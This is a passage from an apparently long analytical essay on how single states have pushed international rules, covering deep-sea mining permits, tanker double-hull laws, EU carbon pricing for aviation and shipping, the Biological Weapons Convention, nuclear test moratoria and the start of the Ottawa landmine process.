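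By 18 November 2026 NOAA had found seven applications from five companies complete enough to proceed and had certified one of The Metals Company's exploration applications, but it had not issued a commercial permit. Conservation groups have sued over that certification, arguing that NOAA withheld documents the public had a right to see (Center for Biological Diversity, *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit*, 2026). The Metals Company expected a decision on its combined application by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). That decision may be only a certification rather than a permit. Van Dyke's *NOAA Commits to First Deep-Sea Mining Certification Within Two Months*, a post sympathetic to the industry, reports that a NOAA official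 promised the first commercial certification within two months and the first permit within twelve.

The administration is also leasing the seabed off American Samoa. Nobody disputes its right to do this under international law, because the shelf doctrine that Truman started covers that seabed. In November a company bid $6 million for more than 31 million acres there, according to Inside Climate News' *Trump administration sells first deep-sea mining leases for 19 cents an acre* (2026). Domestic law has been the obstacle. Common Dreams' *After First Deep-Sea Mining Auction, Court Affirms 'Reckless' Trump Plan Violates US* (2026) reported on 30 November that a federal court had halted the Pacific plans because regulators had failed to assess the risks to endangered species.

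The order influenced the ISA's leadership more than its members. Secretary-General Leticia Carvalho had said that the mining code could take several more years, but by March 2026 she wanted it finished by the end of the year. Grist's *Indigenous rights, the environment, and international law* attributes this change partly to Trump's policy. In The Spokesman-Review's *Can nations agree how to mine the sea?* she called agreement "absolutely existential". A&O Shearman's *Deep Sea Mining In 2026* (2026) records that the Council left benefit-sharing, liability and environmental compensation unresolved in March. The annual session ended in late July without a code.

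American pressure works poorly here because adopting a mining code would not end it. Emma Wilson of the Deep Sea Conservation Coalition told Grist that a code would not bring "unilateral actors" back to the ISA. In the early 1990s, other governments could hope that a better mining chapter would bring the United States into the treaty. This time, Washington has not named a concession that would make it stop issuing permits. Countries that want a moratorium would give up their main aim if they agreed to a code, and they would get nothing in return.

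The United States could still try to change the law by practice, as it did with the continental shelf. NOAA's *Deep Seabed Hard Minerals Mining* treats the ISA as the regulator only for parties to the convention. On this view, other countries may mine under their own laws, a position the United States has asserted since before the convention existed. But its record of objection is uneven. It supported the 1970 declaration, signed the 1994 agreement and, according to The Spokesman-Review, followed the ISA's standards until recently. According to Legal 500, unilateral permits arguably violate customary law.

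Other states also have less reason to imitate this claim than they had in 1945. Copying Truman gave a coastal state the resources off its own shores and took nothing from the United States. The nodules in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone are a shared stock, and the ISA has already granted 17 exploration contracts there. The contract holders and their sponsoring states would lose if others mined the same ground. The convention forbids its parties to recognise mineral rights acquired outside its system, so a company with an American permit might struggle to sell or process its nodules in most of the world. In response to The Metals Company's plans, the ISA opened an inquiry into whether the Nauru and Tonga contractors had broken their obligations. But in July the Council extended a disputed exploration contract, according to Eco-Business' *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules, extends disputed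 exploration deal*. If members object to American permits but keep doing business with the companies that hold them, their protests will do less to protect the rule.

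## Can a large market impose a global rule on ships and aircraft?

Canada's power over ships passing through the Arctic depended on whether other states accepted its claim. A government has much more control over ships that enter its ports, because it can turn away any that don't meet its conditions. An owner who dislikes the conditions can trade elsewhere, but few can afford to give up a market the size of the United States or the European Union. Airlines face the same choice, since their aircraft have to land in a market to serve it.

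Two UN agencies make the worldwide rules: the International Maritime Organization (IMO) for shipping and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) for international aviation. The IMO's main pollution treaty, MARPOL, is fairly easy to amend. Two thirds of the parties that vote can adopt a change to its technical rules. The change then takes effect without ratification unless the objectors make up a third of the parties or register half the world's merchant tonnage. The tonnage test gives weight to Liberia and Panama, which have small economies but are the flag states (countries of registration) for roughly 30 percent of that tonnage between them.

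### The American double-hull law

In March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska and spilled about 37,000 tonnes of crude oil. The ship had a single hull, so only one layer of steel separated the oil from the sea. A double hull has two layers about two metres apart, and a minor collision or grounding may tear the outer one without reaching the cargo. The United States had proposed double bottoms, a partial version of this design, at international conferences in 1973 and 1978. Other governments rejected the idea both times, largely because of the cost.

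After the Alaskan spill, Congress acted alone. The Oil Pollution Act of August 1990 required double hulls on new tankers calling at American ports. It phased out calls by existing single-hull tankers between 1995 and 2010, with a few exceptions until 2015. The United States risked paying more for its oil, since tanker owners could pass on their costs or stay away. Shell announced in 1990 that it would keep its own tankers out of most American ports because American law exposed owners to unlimited liability for spills. But the United States bought about a quarter of internationally traded oil, and most owners kept sending tankers there.

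In March 1992 IMO members adopted most of the American rule. Larger tankers ordered from July 1993 needed a double hull or an equivalent design, and owners had to convert or retire existing ones at 25 or 30 years old. Members accepted one alternative that Japan favoured, a tanker with an extra deck halfway down, which uses sea pressure to hold the oil in if the bottom tears. The United States rejected this design, declined to be bound by the IMO rule, and kept its own stricter one.

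The spill alone, without the American law, is a weak explanation for the international rule, because the *Amoco Cadiz* had spilled six times as much oil off Brittany in 1978 and no double-hull rule followed in the next decade. The age of the fleet is a better alternative explanation. Owners had ordered many tankers in the 1970s and would soon have to replace them, so the early 1990s were a convenient time to change the design. That would explain why the new rule met little resistance, but not why governments chose the design that Congress had just required.

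### Why owners and flag states wanted one rule

A tanker stays in service for about 25 years, and its owner can't know where the business will be over that time. A double hull added roughly 10 to 15 percent to the price of a new ship. An owner who bought a single-hull tanker in 1991 to save this money got a ship that could never serve the United States and would be harder to sell. Owners who paid for double hulls wanted their competitors to bear the same cost, as one would expect from Kelsey's account of industry lobbying.

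Flag states also had an interest in a global rule. They earn fees by registering ships, and the certificates they issue are worth more if every port accepts them. Different rules in each large market would reduce that value and weaken the IMO, where flag states have a good deal of influence. Coastal states without a double-hull law had reason to want a global rule too, because owners would send old tankers that could no longer sail to America to other coasts. The American law thus made the absence of a global rule worse even for countries that sold nothing to the United States.

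Europe used the same pressure about ten years later. In December 1999 the *Erika*, a single-hull tanker, broke up off Brittany and spilled about 20,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed a regional timetable for retiring such ships, and in April 2001 the IMO agreed to phase most of them out by 2015. In November 2002 the *Prestige* sank off Spain and spilled more than 60,000 tonnes. The EU passed a law in July 2003 that barred single-hull tankers carrying heavy oil from its ports within three months. It also moved up the final date for all single-hull tankers, to 2005 for the oldest designs and 2010 for the others.

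The IMO held an extra session that December and adopted the same two dates. It let flag states keep some sound ships in service after 2010, but any port could refuse them, so the EU did not have to relax its law. IMO members took five months to match the European law, compared with nineteen to respond to the American act. By 2003 roughly half the world's tanker tonnage already had double hulls, so many owners lost nothing by agreeing and could expect less competition from older ships.

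### Europe puts a carbon price on foreign airlines

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 left greenhouse gases from international flights and shipping to ICAO and the IMO. Ten years later ICAO's members had still not agreed on a binding limit. In 2008 the EU therefore passed a law bringing every flight into or out of its airports under its Emissions Trading System (ETS) from January 2012. Companies in the ETS must hand over an allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit, and the EU reduces the supply of allowances over time.

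The law covered the whole flight, so an American airline flying from San Francisco to London needed allowances for its emissions over Nevada and the Atlantic as well as over Britain. The EU offered to exempt flights arriving from any country that took equivalent measures.

Three American airlines and their trade association sued in London, and the case went to the EU's highest court, which upheld the law in December 2011. It reasoned that the EU was regulating only aircraft that used its airports, and could count emissions from elsewhere because they also affected Europe's environment. The claimants had relied partly on the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty that governs international aviation. The court held that it could not use the convention to strike down an EU law because the EU, unlike its member states, is not a party to it, an argument that governments outside Europe had no reason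 to find persuasive.

Foreign governments could retaliate against the EU for including their airlines in its emissions trading scheme, which tanker owners could not do over ship rules. In February 2012 more than twenty governments met in Moscow and listed possible countermeasures, including charges on European airlines and a halt to talks on new routes. China and India told their airlines not to comply, and Airbus complained that China was holding up orders worth billions of dollars. The US Congress passed a law allowing the transportation secretary to forbid American airlines to take part. Airlines that wanted to comply risked breaking the law at home, and to enforce the scheme the EU would have had to fine Chinese and American companies or ban them from its airports.

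The charge was small. A return economy flight across the Atlantic emits about a tonne of carbon dioxide per passenger, allowances cost around €7 in late 2012, and airlines received most of theirs free. The other governments objected mainly to the idea that Europe could charge their companies for emissions outside its territory.

On 12 November 2012, two weeks before President Barack Obama signed the American law, the Commission proposed to "stop the clock" on the ETS for flights between Europe and the rest of the world. Flights within Europe stayed in the scheme. The Commission pointed out that ICAO had just formed a high-level group to work on a global measure. *EU Aviation between Crisis and Climate Policy* (Brazzola, 2026) attributes the retreat mainly to pressure from China and the United States, and notes that the EU made it conditional on ICAO finding a global solution.

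### What the global scheme requires

ICAO's members promised in 2013 to agree on a global scheme within three years, and in October 2016 they adopted the Carbon Offsetting and Reduction Scheme for International Aviation, or CORSIA. Under CORSIA, airlines may emit any amount but must buy credits to offset emissions above a baseline. The credits come from projects in other industries that are supposed to reduce emissions. ICAO first set the baseline at about 2020 emissions. After the pandemic sharply reduced air traffic that year, it settled on 85 percent of 2019 emissions.

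Suppose the airlines on the covered routes emitted 100 million tonnes in 2019 and emit 110 million today. They would have to offset 25 million tonnes. Brazzola puts the price of a credit at $10 to $22, so at $15 they would pay $375 million. If the same flights were in the ETS, the airlines would need allowances for all 110 million tonnes, because aviation no longer gets general free allowances. Reuters' *EU Softens Carbon Market to Ease Pressure on Industry* (2026) put the July price of an allowance at €78.58. At that price, the airlines would pay about €8.6 billion, more than twenty times as much.

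CORSIA's coverage is also incomplete. The scheme is voluntary until 2027, and a route counts only if the countries at both ends take part. Russia, India, Brazil and China have stayed out, so Brazzola estimates that it covers only about 60 percent of emissions from international aviation. IATA (2026), the airlines' association, expects coverage to reach about 85 percent when the scheme becomes mandatory for most large aviation countries in 2027. Even then, ICAO will depend on national governments to enforce it. In *Joint letter aviation ETS scope extension* (2026), campaigners complain that China, India, Russia, Brazil and the United States have not put the scheme into national law.

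The same letter cites a projection that CORSIA will cover only 26 percent of the EU's aviation emissions by 2035. These figures probably differ because the higher ones count every tonne emitted on a participating route, including the part below the baseline, which airlines don't have to offset. In the example above, they offset 25 million of 110 million tonnes, or 23 percent.

### Did the EU force CORSIA or retreat to it?

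On one reading, the EU forced ICAO to adopt CORSIA, the world's first global carbon scheme for an industry. ICAO had produced no binding measure in the ten years before the European law, but began serious work while the law was causing a crisis and finished four years later. The EU had only suspended its charge on intercontinental flights and would bring it back unless ICAO delivered a global scheme, so other governments had to weigh such a scheme against the return of the European one. Even in a statement criticising the EU, ICAO (2026) acknowledged the EU's "instrumental role in building consensus" for CORSIA.

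The other reading is that foreign governments persuaded the EU to give up a much stronger law. The ETS would have put a falling limit on emissions from intercontinental flights, while CORSIA lets them grow at a low price. The EU extended the suspension in 2014, 2017 and 2023, which was longer than the results seemed to justify. Repeated postponement weakened its threat, and by the third extension other governments had little reason to expect the original law to return.

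These readings are reasonably consistent if the European law determined when ICAO acted and the retaliation determined how much it did. The timing has other possible causes. The airlines' own association backed a single global offsetting scheme in 2013, and the Paris climate agreement of 2015 made some result for aviation more likely. But the airlines wanted a global scheme partly to avoid a patchwork of regional ones, and they had seen from the European law what that patchwork might look like.

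### A smaller second attempt

EU law required the Commission to judge by July 2026 whether CORSIA was good enough, including whether the participating countries accounted for more than 70 percent of international aviation emissions. The Commission concluded that it was not, according to GreenAir News. On 17 July the Commission proposed extending the ETS from 2029 to flights leaving Europe for destinations within 5,000 kilometres of Frankfurt. It found CORSIA not "yet" sufficiently strengthened, and its proposal does not cover all departures, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *European Commission Proposes to Extend EU ETS to International Flights Beyond Europe*.

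The radius covers Istanbul and Dubai but not the United States, China, India or Brazil. Exame's *Nova regra da UE para aviação cobra emissões* (2026), citing the Financial Times, says the Commission first planned to cover every departing flight. The Commission's transport, industry and trade officials resisted, partly because they feared retaliation. Covering nearby hubs also makes it harder to avoid the charge on long journeys by changing planes just outside Europe.

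The Commission's smaller radius leaves out most of the extra emissions the system could cover. Brazzola estimates that covering all departures would add about 80 million tonnes a year to the 64 million already in the system. Transport & Environment, a campaign group, estimates that the Commission's version would add 21 million. That version includes no flights to America, but the US Department of Transportation still said it was "deeply concerned" and would take steps as needed.

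The Commission has again attached a condition. According to its *Questions and answers on the EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS) review* (2026), airlines could deduct what they pay under CORSIA. In 2032 the Commission would reassess the scheme, then either withdraw the charge from most flights leaving Europe or consider extending it to all of them. The European Parliament and the member states still have to agree, and European airlines are lobbying against the extension. Brazzola reports that easyJet and Ryanair once supported it but now oppose it. The existing exemption was due to expire on 31 December 2026, well before those negotiations could finish.

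### The carbon price for ships

The EU extended the ETS to shipping in January 2024 and avoided some of its earlier mistakes. Shipping companies pay for all of their large ships' emissions between EU ports, whatever flag the ships fly, but for only half on voyages to or from other countries, leaving the other half for others to regulate. The EU phased in the charge over three years. It also promised a review to prevent double payment if the IMO adopted its own price, and said it would consider charging for more than half of the emissions on international voyages if the IMO had adopted nothing by 2028. No government retaliated as China and the United States had in 2012.

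Ships can reduce the charge by adding a stop. Suppose a container ship emits 2,000 tonnes between Singapore and Rotterdam, 300 of them after passing Morocco. On a direct voyage, it needs allowances for half its emissions, or 1,000. If it stopped in Morocco and the law treated the rest as a new voyage, it would need only 150. The EU therefore keeps a list of nearby ports where a stop to transfer containers doesn't count.

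In April 2025 IMO members approved a draft global system, the Net-Zero Framework, by 63 votes to 16. It would limit the greenhouse gases a ship emits per unit of energy it uses, and tighten the limits over time. Ships that exceeded the limits would have to buy "remedial units", and the money would go into a fund for cleaner shipping, partly to help developing countries. The rules would apply to ships above 5,000 gross tonnes, which produce more than 85 percent of the industry's emissions, according to PortNews' *IMO postpones vote on global shipping emissions rules until at least 2027* (2026).

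The European charge may have helped, because owners trading with Europe were going to pay for carbon anyway and preferred a single system. But Pacific island states had spent years campaigning for a levy, and in 2023 the IMO had already set a target of net-zero emissions by about 2050. The framework is therefore harder to trace to one law than the double-hull rule is.

The framework was due for adoption in October 2025. Beforehand, the United States threatened countries that backed it with sanctions and visa restrictions, according to WSOC-TV's *Countries again delay decision on global fee for shipping emissions* (2026). Saudi Arabia then moved to adjourn for a year and won the vote 57 to 49. Opponents had the easier task because adjourning needed only a simple majority, while adoption needed two thirds. A government worried about American penalties could also vote for a delay without rejecting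 the framework it had approved in April.

The majority for delay did not last. In spring 2026, researchers at University College London counted 59 countries in favour of using the framework as the basis for further work and 51 in favour of reopening it (Ship & Bunker, *MEPC 84*). Five countries had switched back to supporting it and ten had moved from abstention. That suggests the American threats had moved some votes in October, though supporters were still well short of 74, or two thirds of the 110 countries counted. The US State Department named Liberia and Panama among its partners (Schuler 2026, *IMO Climate Talks Stay Alive as Carbon Plan Survives U.S. Pushback*). Because of the tonnage registered there, these two countries could help block an amendment even after the IMO had adopted it.

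The talks resumed in London in late November and ended on 4 December without a vote on adoption. IMO Secretary-General Arsenio Dominguez argued that forcing a decision could make it harder to write the detailed rules afterwards (Gao, 2026, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*). Members instead approved an outline for a new text. It replaces the two sets of emission limits with one that would split in two at an unspecified date (Carbon Brief, 2026, *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations*). It would also let companies meet their obligations by investing in cleaner shipping projects, from which they could earn a return. A group that includes Saudi Arabia and Iraq proposed the investment option.

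Negotiators will take up the new text in April 2027, and the rules could not apply to ships before 2030. The United States still rejects any mandatory carbon price and proposes a voluntary reward scheme, according to MarineLink's *IMO Talks End Without Decision on Shipping Carbon Price* (2026). The European charge remains in force, so ships on European routes pay a carbon price even without a global rule.

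### Why the tanker rules spread

| Move | Cost of complying | Ways around it | Government retaliation | Global result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US double-hull law, 1990 | About 10 to 15 percent on a new tanker | Use old tankers elsewhere | None of note | Comparable rule in 1992 |
| EU single-hull ban, 2003 | Early retirement of old tankers | Use old tankers elsewhere | None of note | Matching dates in five months |
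| EU carbon price on flights, 2012 | A few euros per long-haul passenger | Change planes outside Europe | United States, China, India and others | Weaker scheme in 2016 |
| EU carbon price on ships, 2024 | A large and recurring addition to fuel costs | Stop at a nearby port | Little against the EU, but US threats against supporters of a global price | None so far |

The cheapest of these measures provoked the strongest retaliation, so cost alone doesn't explain the pattern, but it matters more for shipping. Burning a tonne of fuel oil emits about three tonnes of carbon dioxide, so at July's allowance price the operator of a ship sailing between EU ports pays around €240 on top of the price of each tonne of fuel. Cleaner fuels cost even more. At the October prices in Singapore reported in Cyprus Mail's *IMO chief warns of another six-month delay* (2026), sustainable methanol cost more than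 twice as much as ordinary fuel for the same energy. Governments of countries that export oil or depend on cheap freight therefore have a continuing reason to resist a worldwide carbon price.

Complying with the American double-hull rule also did much more to create support for a global rule than complying with Europe's carbon charge does. Once an owner had built a tanker for the American market, it met the standard on every other route, so a global rule cost that owner nothing more. The carbon charge applies to each voyage separately, so an airline or shipowner can pay it in Europe and go on burning cheap fuel elsewhere. Diversion also strengthened the case for a global double-hull rule, because old tankers kept out of American ports could move to other countries' waters. Diversion to avoid the carbon charge can instead benefit other countries, as when a passenger changes planes in Istanbul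 and brings business to Turkey.

In aviation, the size of the states that retaliated probably mattered most. Many single-hull tankers flew the flags of small states that could do little to hurt the United States or the EU. But the United States and China backed the airlines, and China could punish Airbus, which had no part in the dispute. In shipping, the United States used its own market against governments that supported a global price on emissions, so the IMO's members faced opposing pressure from two large markets.

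Four cases can't separate these causes, especially since both tanker laws followed highly visible disasters. The Commission's aviation proposal could be a better test, because it would bring back much the same charge but leave out flights to the countries that retaliated most effectively in 2012. If Turkey and the United Arab Emirates object but their airlines pay, that would support the view that the EU gave way in 2012 because of which countries retaliated.

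## Can one state lead others to ban a weapon?

Governments that want to ban a weapon have mostly either given it up first and hoped that others would follow, or left the forum where talks had stalled and made a treaty with whoever was willing to sign. They can't stop a foreign army from building a weapon by closing a market to it, the way they can turn single-hull tankers away from their ports.

### Nixon renounces biological weapons

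The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war but let states make and store them. Many of its members also reserved the right to retaliate in kind. In the 1960s governments at the disarmament talks in Geneva wanted to go further but disagreed over whether one treaty should cover both kinds of weapon. The Soviet Union and many non-aligned countries insisted that it should. Chemical weapons were harder to ban because several armies still counted on them as a deterrent and would not give them up without inspections.

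In 1968 Britain proposed treating biological and chemical weapons separately, and in July 1969 it submitted a draft convention on biological weapons alone. The draft would have banned their production, possession and use, and let the UN Secretary-General investigate alleged attacks. The Soviet Union replied in September with a draft that covered both.

On 25 November 1969 Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, including those meant only to incapacitate, and endorsed the aims of the British draft. He asked for nothing in return. In February 1970 he extended the decision to toxins, the poisons that living organisms produce. Over the next three years the United States destroyed its whole stockpile, as Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* recounts.

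Nixon gave up a working biological arsenal. According to Tucker and Mahan (2009), in *President Nixon’s Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program*, both superpowers had advanced biological weapons by the late 1960s, and the American programme had only just reached fruition after 25 years of effort. But these weapons added little to the security of a country with nuclear weapons. Germs act slowly, and their effect depends on the weather. Nixon told his speechwriter William Safire that the United States would never use them and would answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons. Biological weapons could also give poorer countries a cheap means of mass killing, so Washington gained if other governments came to see them as useless. Nixon's order also kept the chemical programme as a deterrent and limited biological research to defence, according to the Virtual Biosecurity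 Center's *United States Policy on Chemical Warfare Program and Bacteriological/Biological Research Program*.

In March 1971 the Soviet Union dropped its demand for a single treaty on chemical and biological weapons and submitted a draft on biological weapons and toxins alone. The two superpowers presented identical texts in August, and the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972. It was the first treaty to ban the possession of an entire class of weapons. The equivalent treaty on chemical weapons did not open for signature until 1993, which suggests that Britain was right to separate them.

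Nixon's announcement could have contributed to the Soviet change of position sixteen months later, but relations between the superpowers were improving anyway, and the British draft already contained the idea that ended the deadlock. Nixon's main contribution was probably to remove the United States as a possible holdout. Washington had reserved judgement on the British draft while it reviewed its own programme, and it could hardly have persuaded others to ban a weapon that it was still making.

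### A treaty without inspectors

The superpowers' text dropped the Secretary-General's power to investigate. A member that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto an inquiry. Inspections would have been difficult anyway, because a factory can use the same equipment to grow bacteria for vaccines and weapons.

The Soviet Union signed the convention in 1972 and ratified it in 1975. Between those dates it set up Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to do civilian research and became the centre of a weapons programme employing tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. President Boris Yeltsin of Russia admitted to the programme only in 1992. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who left for the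 United States that year, later wrote that he and his colleagues had never believed Nixon's announcement.

If Soviet leaders expected not to get caught, signing the treaty and cheating was better for them than complying or refusing to sign. They could look cooperative and keep a weapon that their main rival had given up. This is a severe form of free-riding, and signing hid it. Nixon's restraint therefore looks more successful than it was, because the treaty came after it.

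Soviet leaders took great trouble to hide the programme, so they apparently thought exposure would harm them. Most other members have complied, as far as anyone knows. But governments never added inspections to the convention. They spent six years drafting a protocol to do so, and the United States rejected it in 2001. The Soviet programme did the United States less harm than it might have, because American security did not depend on Soviet compliance. A government that gave up a weapon it relied on would take a much larger risk.

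### Four pauses in nuclear testing

Nuclear testing allows a closer comparison, because governments announced a halt or a conditional halt on four occasions and their rivals responded differently.

The Soviet Union declared the first unilateral moratorium on nuclear testing on 31 March 1958, just after finishing an intensive series of tests. The United States and Britain went ahead with the tests they were about to begin. In August President Dwight Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year from 31 October, when talks on a test ban would open in Geneva, if the Soviet Union stopped too. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September and exploded its last device of the year on 3 November. None of the three countries tested for the next 34 months, while their diplomats argued over inspections. In Eisenhower's last year in office the talks lost momentum, and France began testing. On 1 September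 1961 the Soviet Union resumed with a series it had obviously been preparing for some time, and the United States followed two weeks later.

President John F. Kennedy made a narrower pledge in a speech on 10 June 1963, saying that the United States would not test in the atmosphere so long as other states did not. On 5 August the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on how many inspections a year were needed to detect cheating.

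The speech fits Osgood's advice to begin with a small step, but it was only part of the reason the two sides agreed to a partial ban. Washington and London had already offered one in August 1962. The Cuban missile crisis two months later frightened both sides, and Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had agreed to receive the Western negotiators shortly before Kennedy spoke. The pledge probably made it easier for Khrushchev to accept an offer he had turned down.

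On 6 August 1985 the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev stopped all Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. He extended the halt several times, but the United States carried out more than twenty tests before the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987. The Reagan administration pointed out that the Soviet Union had tested heavily before stopping, and argued that nobody could reliably detect small underground explosions. But it said the United States would have to keep testing for as long as it relied on nuclear weapons, so better monitoring alone would not have changed its answer. It wanted new warheads and was studying a missile defence that used lasers powered by nuclear explosions.

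Gorbachev's effort still had some results. In 1986 he let American scientists set up seismic instruments near the main Soviet test site, which weakened the argument that Moscow would never accept monitoring on its territory. Full negotiations on testing began in November 1987, and in 1990 the two governments agreed on how to verify compliance with older treaties that limited the size of underground tests.

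Gorbachev announced another halt to nuclear tests in October 1991, in a speech that also responded to President George H. W. Bush's decision to withdraw short-range nuclear weapons. France suspended its tests in April 1992. Bush opposed a halt, but Congress imposed a nine-month one that autumn, and President Bill Clinton extended it. Britain tested in Nevada, so it had to stop as well. Talks on a comprehensive ban opened in January 1994. China kept testing until July 1996, and France broke its halt with six tests in 1995 and 1996, so the negotiations did not depend on every state halting its tests.

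| Halt | What the other side wanted | Its response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1958 | To finish its own tests first | Stopped seven months later | A pause without a treaty, until 1961 |
| Kennedy, 1963 | A ban that did not require inspectors | Negotiated at once | Partial ban in eight weeks |
| Soviet Union, 1985 | To test new warheads | Kept testing | Soviet tests resumed in 1987 |
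| Soviet Union and France, 1991–92 | Fewer new warheads, and Congress wanted a halt | Stopped within a year | Comprehensive ban adopted in 1996 |

Whether the rival still needed to test seems to explain its response better than the sincerity of the pledge. Gorbachev made a real sacrifice by keeping Soviet weapons designers from testing for more than eighteen months, but the United States kept testing. Kennedy gave up very little, because the United States had completed a large series of atmospheric tests the previous November and could continue underground. Khrushchev could match him while giving up just as little.

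The agreements also needed terms that each government could check. An atmospheric explosion spreads radioactive debris that other countries can collect, so the 1963 ban needed no inspectors. Both sides paused testing in 1958, but without a treaty each could prepare in secret and choose when to resume, and the pause did not last. In 1963 negotiators had a draft ready and turned a pledge into a binding treaty before either side had time to reconsider.

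The end of the Cold War, as well as the exchange of pledges, led to the American halt of 1992. Congress had come close to restricting tests in 1986, when Gorbachev's halt strengthened the case for doing so, but supporters didn't have enough votes until the Cold War ended. In 1995 the nuclear powers promised to complete a comprehensive test ban by 1996, as part of the bargain that made permanent the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. The voluntary halts made this promise easier to give, but they were not the only reason for it.

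### A ban that isn't in force

India was able to block the comprehensive nuclear test ban in August 1996 because the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva forum that had negotiated it, worked by consensus. Australia then took the text to the UN General Assembly, where India had no veto, and 158 states voted for it on 10 September. But the negotiators had already written into the treaty that 44 named states must ratify it before it takes effect, so any one of them can keep it from taking effect.

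The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty still lacks ratification by nine of the states it needs to take effect. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified it, while India, Pakistan and North Korea have done neither. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Tonga's ratification in August 2026 brought the number of parties to 179, according to ETV Bharat's *UN Spotlights Nuclear Weapon States' Refusal To Ratify Test Ban Treaty* (2026). Even so, countries have carried out fewer than a dozen tests in three decades, compared with more than 2,000 before the treaty. Voluntary restraint has thus prevented most testing, although the ban is still not binding.

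That restraint is now in doubt. In late 2025 President Donald Trump accused Russia and China of testing secretly and said he had ordered American tests "on an equal basis". WTOP News' *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning* (2026) reports that Russia said it would test only if the United States did so first. HotNews.ro's *Rusia avertizează asupra unui „efect de domino”* reports that an American official, Christopher Yeaw, repeated in February 2026 that testing would resume, though not with huge explosions in the atmosphere. He accused China of a ten-tonne underground test on 22 June 2020. China and Russia deny the charges.

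The alleged test had a yield of about ten tonnes, roughly 1,500 times smaller than the 15,000-tonne bomb dropped on Hiroshima. Governments designed the treaty's monitoring network to detect explosions of about 1,000 tonnes. It can detect smaller ones, and Robert Floyd, who heads the organisation that runs it, says it can detect fairly small nuclear explosions anywhere, but it may miss a test of ten tonnes. The American and Russian pledges each depend on what the other side does, and the two governments disagree about what each has already done. Either could therefore resume testing and claim that it was only responding.

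On 30 September 2026, the American agency responsible for nuclear weapons set off chemical rather than nuclear explosives underground in Nevada to improve its methods of detecting low-yield nuclear tests elsewhere (NNSA, 2026). Washington has not made clear whether it will carry out nuclear explosions, according to Türkiye Gazetesi's *ABD'den nükleer test hamlesi! Yerin 300 metre altında patlattılar*. In mid-November, the Russian diplomat Mikhail Ulyanov urged nuclear states to keep their voluntary moratoria but called it "too optimistic" to rule out new tests (Comănescu, 2026, *Tensiuni nucleare la nivel global*). A few days later, Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but they set no date and announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

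The United States has carried out about half of all nuclear tests, so it has more test data than any other country and benefits when nobody tests. Losey (2025), in *Experts*, reports that specialists expect other countries to follow if the United States resumes full tests, and to use the opportunity to catch up. The United States therefore has a selfish reason to keep its halt on testing even if it doubts that others are keeping theirs.

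### When a public promise becomes law

A government can usually abandon a voluntary halt without breaking the law, but the International Court of Justice has recognised an exception. In 1973 Australia and New Zealand sued France over its atmospheric tests in the South Pacific. France had never joined the 1963 test ban. It denied that the court had jurisdiction, did not attend the hearings, and kept testing despite the court's interim order to avoid depositing fallout on the two countries.

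In 1974, while the case was pending, the French president and several ministers said publicly that France would end atmospheric tests after that summer's series. On 20 December the court held, by nine votes to six, that these statements legally bound France. Since this gave Australia and New Zealand what they wanted, the court saw no need to decide whether atmospheric tests were illegal.

The court reasoned that a state can bind itself by a public declaration if it intends to. No other state has to accept the promise or give anything in exchange. Others may rely on it, and good faith requires the state to keep it. The court judged France's intention from the words and the circumstances, especially that the president had spoken as head of state and that France had addressed its statements to the world at large. It also said that judges should read such statements narrowly when they limit a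 state's freedom to act.

Later decisions show how narrow the exception is. Mali's president had said in a press interview that his country would accept a commission's findings on its border with Burkina Faso. In 1986 a chamber of the court held that this statement did not bind Mali, because the two countries could have made an ordinary agreement instead. France had no such option in 1974, since its promise was to everybody. When France announced a new series of underground tests in 1995, New Zealand asked the court to reopen the old case. The court refused because the earlier judgment concerned only atmospheric tests.

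A binding promise also includes whatever conditions the government attached to it. Kennedy's pledge lasted only "so long as other states" refrained, so even if it had been legally binding, it would have lapsed with the next Soviet atmospheric test. Ulyanov calls today's moratoria national and voluntary, which is not how a government would normally describe a legal duty. For a court to enforce a promise, someone must also be able to sue. France ended its general acceptance of the court's jurisdiction in January 1974, and no court could easily hear a case against the United States, Russia or China if one of them tested.

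France also gave up little by making its promise, because it had already prepared to move its tests underground, as the United States and the Soviet Union had done in 1963. The court's judgment made the promise harder to break, but it did not make France concede anything it had been refusing.

### Canada sets a date for a mine ban

When the campaign against landmines began, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm, already restricted their use. Anti-personnel mines explode when somebody steps on them, and they can kill for decades after a war. The treaty's members spent 1995 and early 1996 trying to strengthen these rules, but they decided by consensus, and several large armies wanted to keep their mines. The protocol they adopted in May 1996 required anti-personnel mines to be detectable and some of them to destroy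 themselves after a set time. It did not ban the mines, and it gave governments up to nine years to comply with parts of it.

In October 1996 Canada invited governments that supported a ban on anti-personnel landmines to Ottawa. At the end of the meeting, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised the delegates by inviting them to return by December 1997 to sign a treaty. He had consulted few other governments, and some allied diplomats thought the deadline was absurd. If they had been right, Canada would have embarrassed itself and annoyed the United States without getting a treaty.

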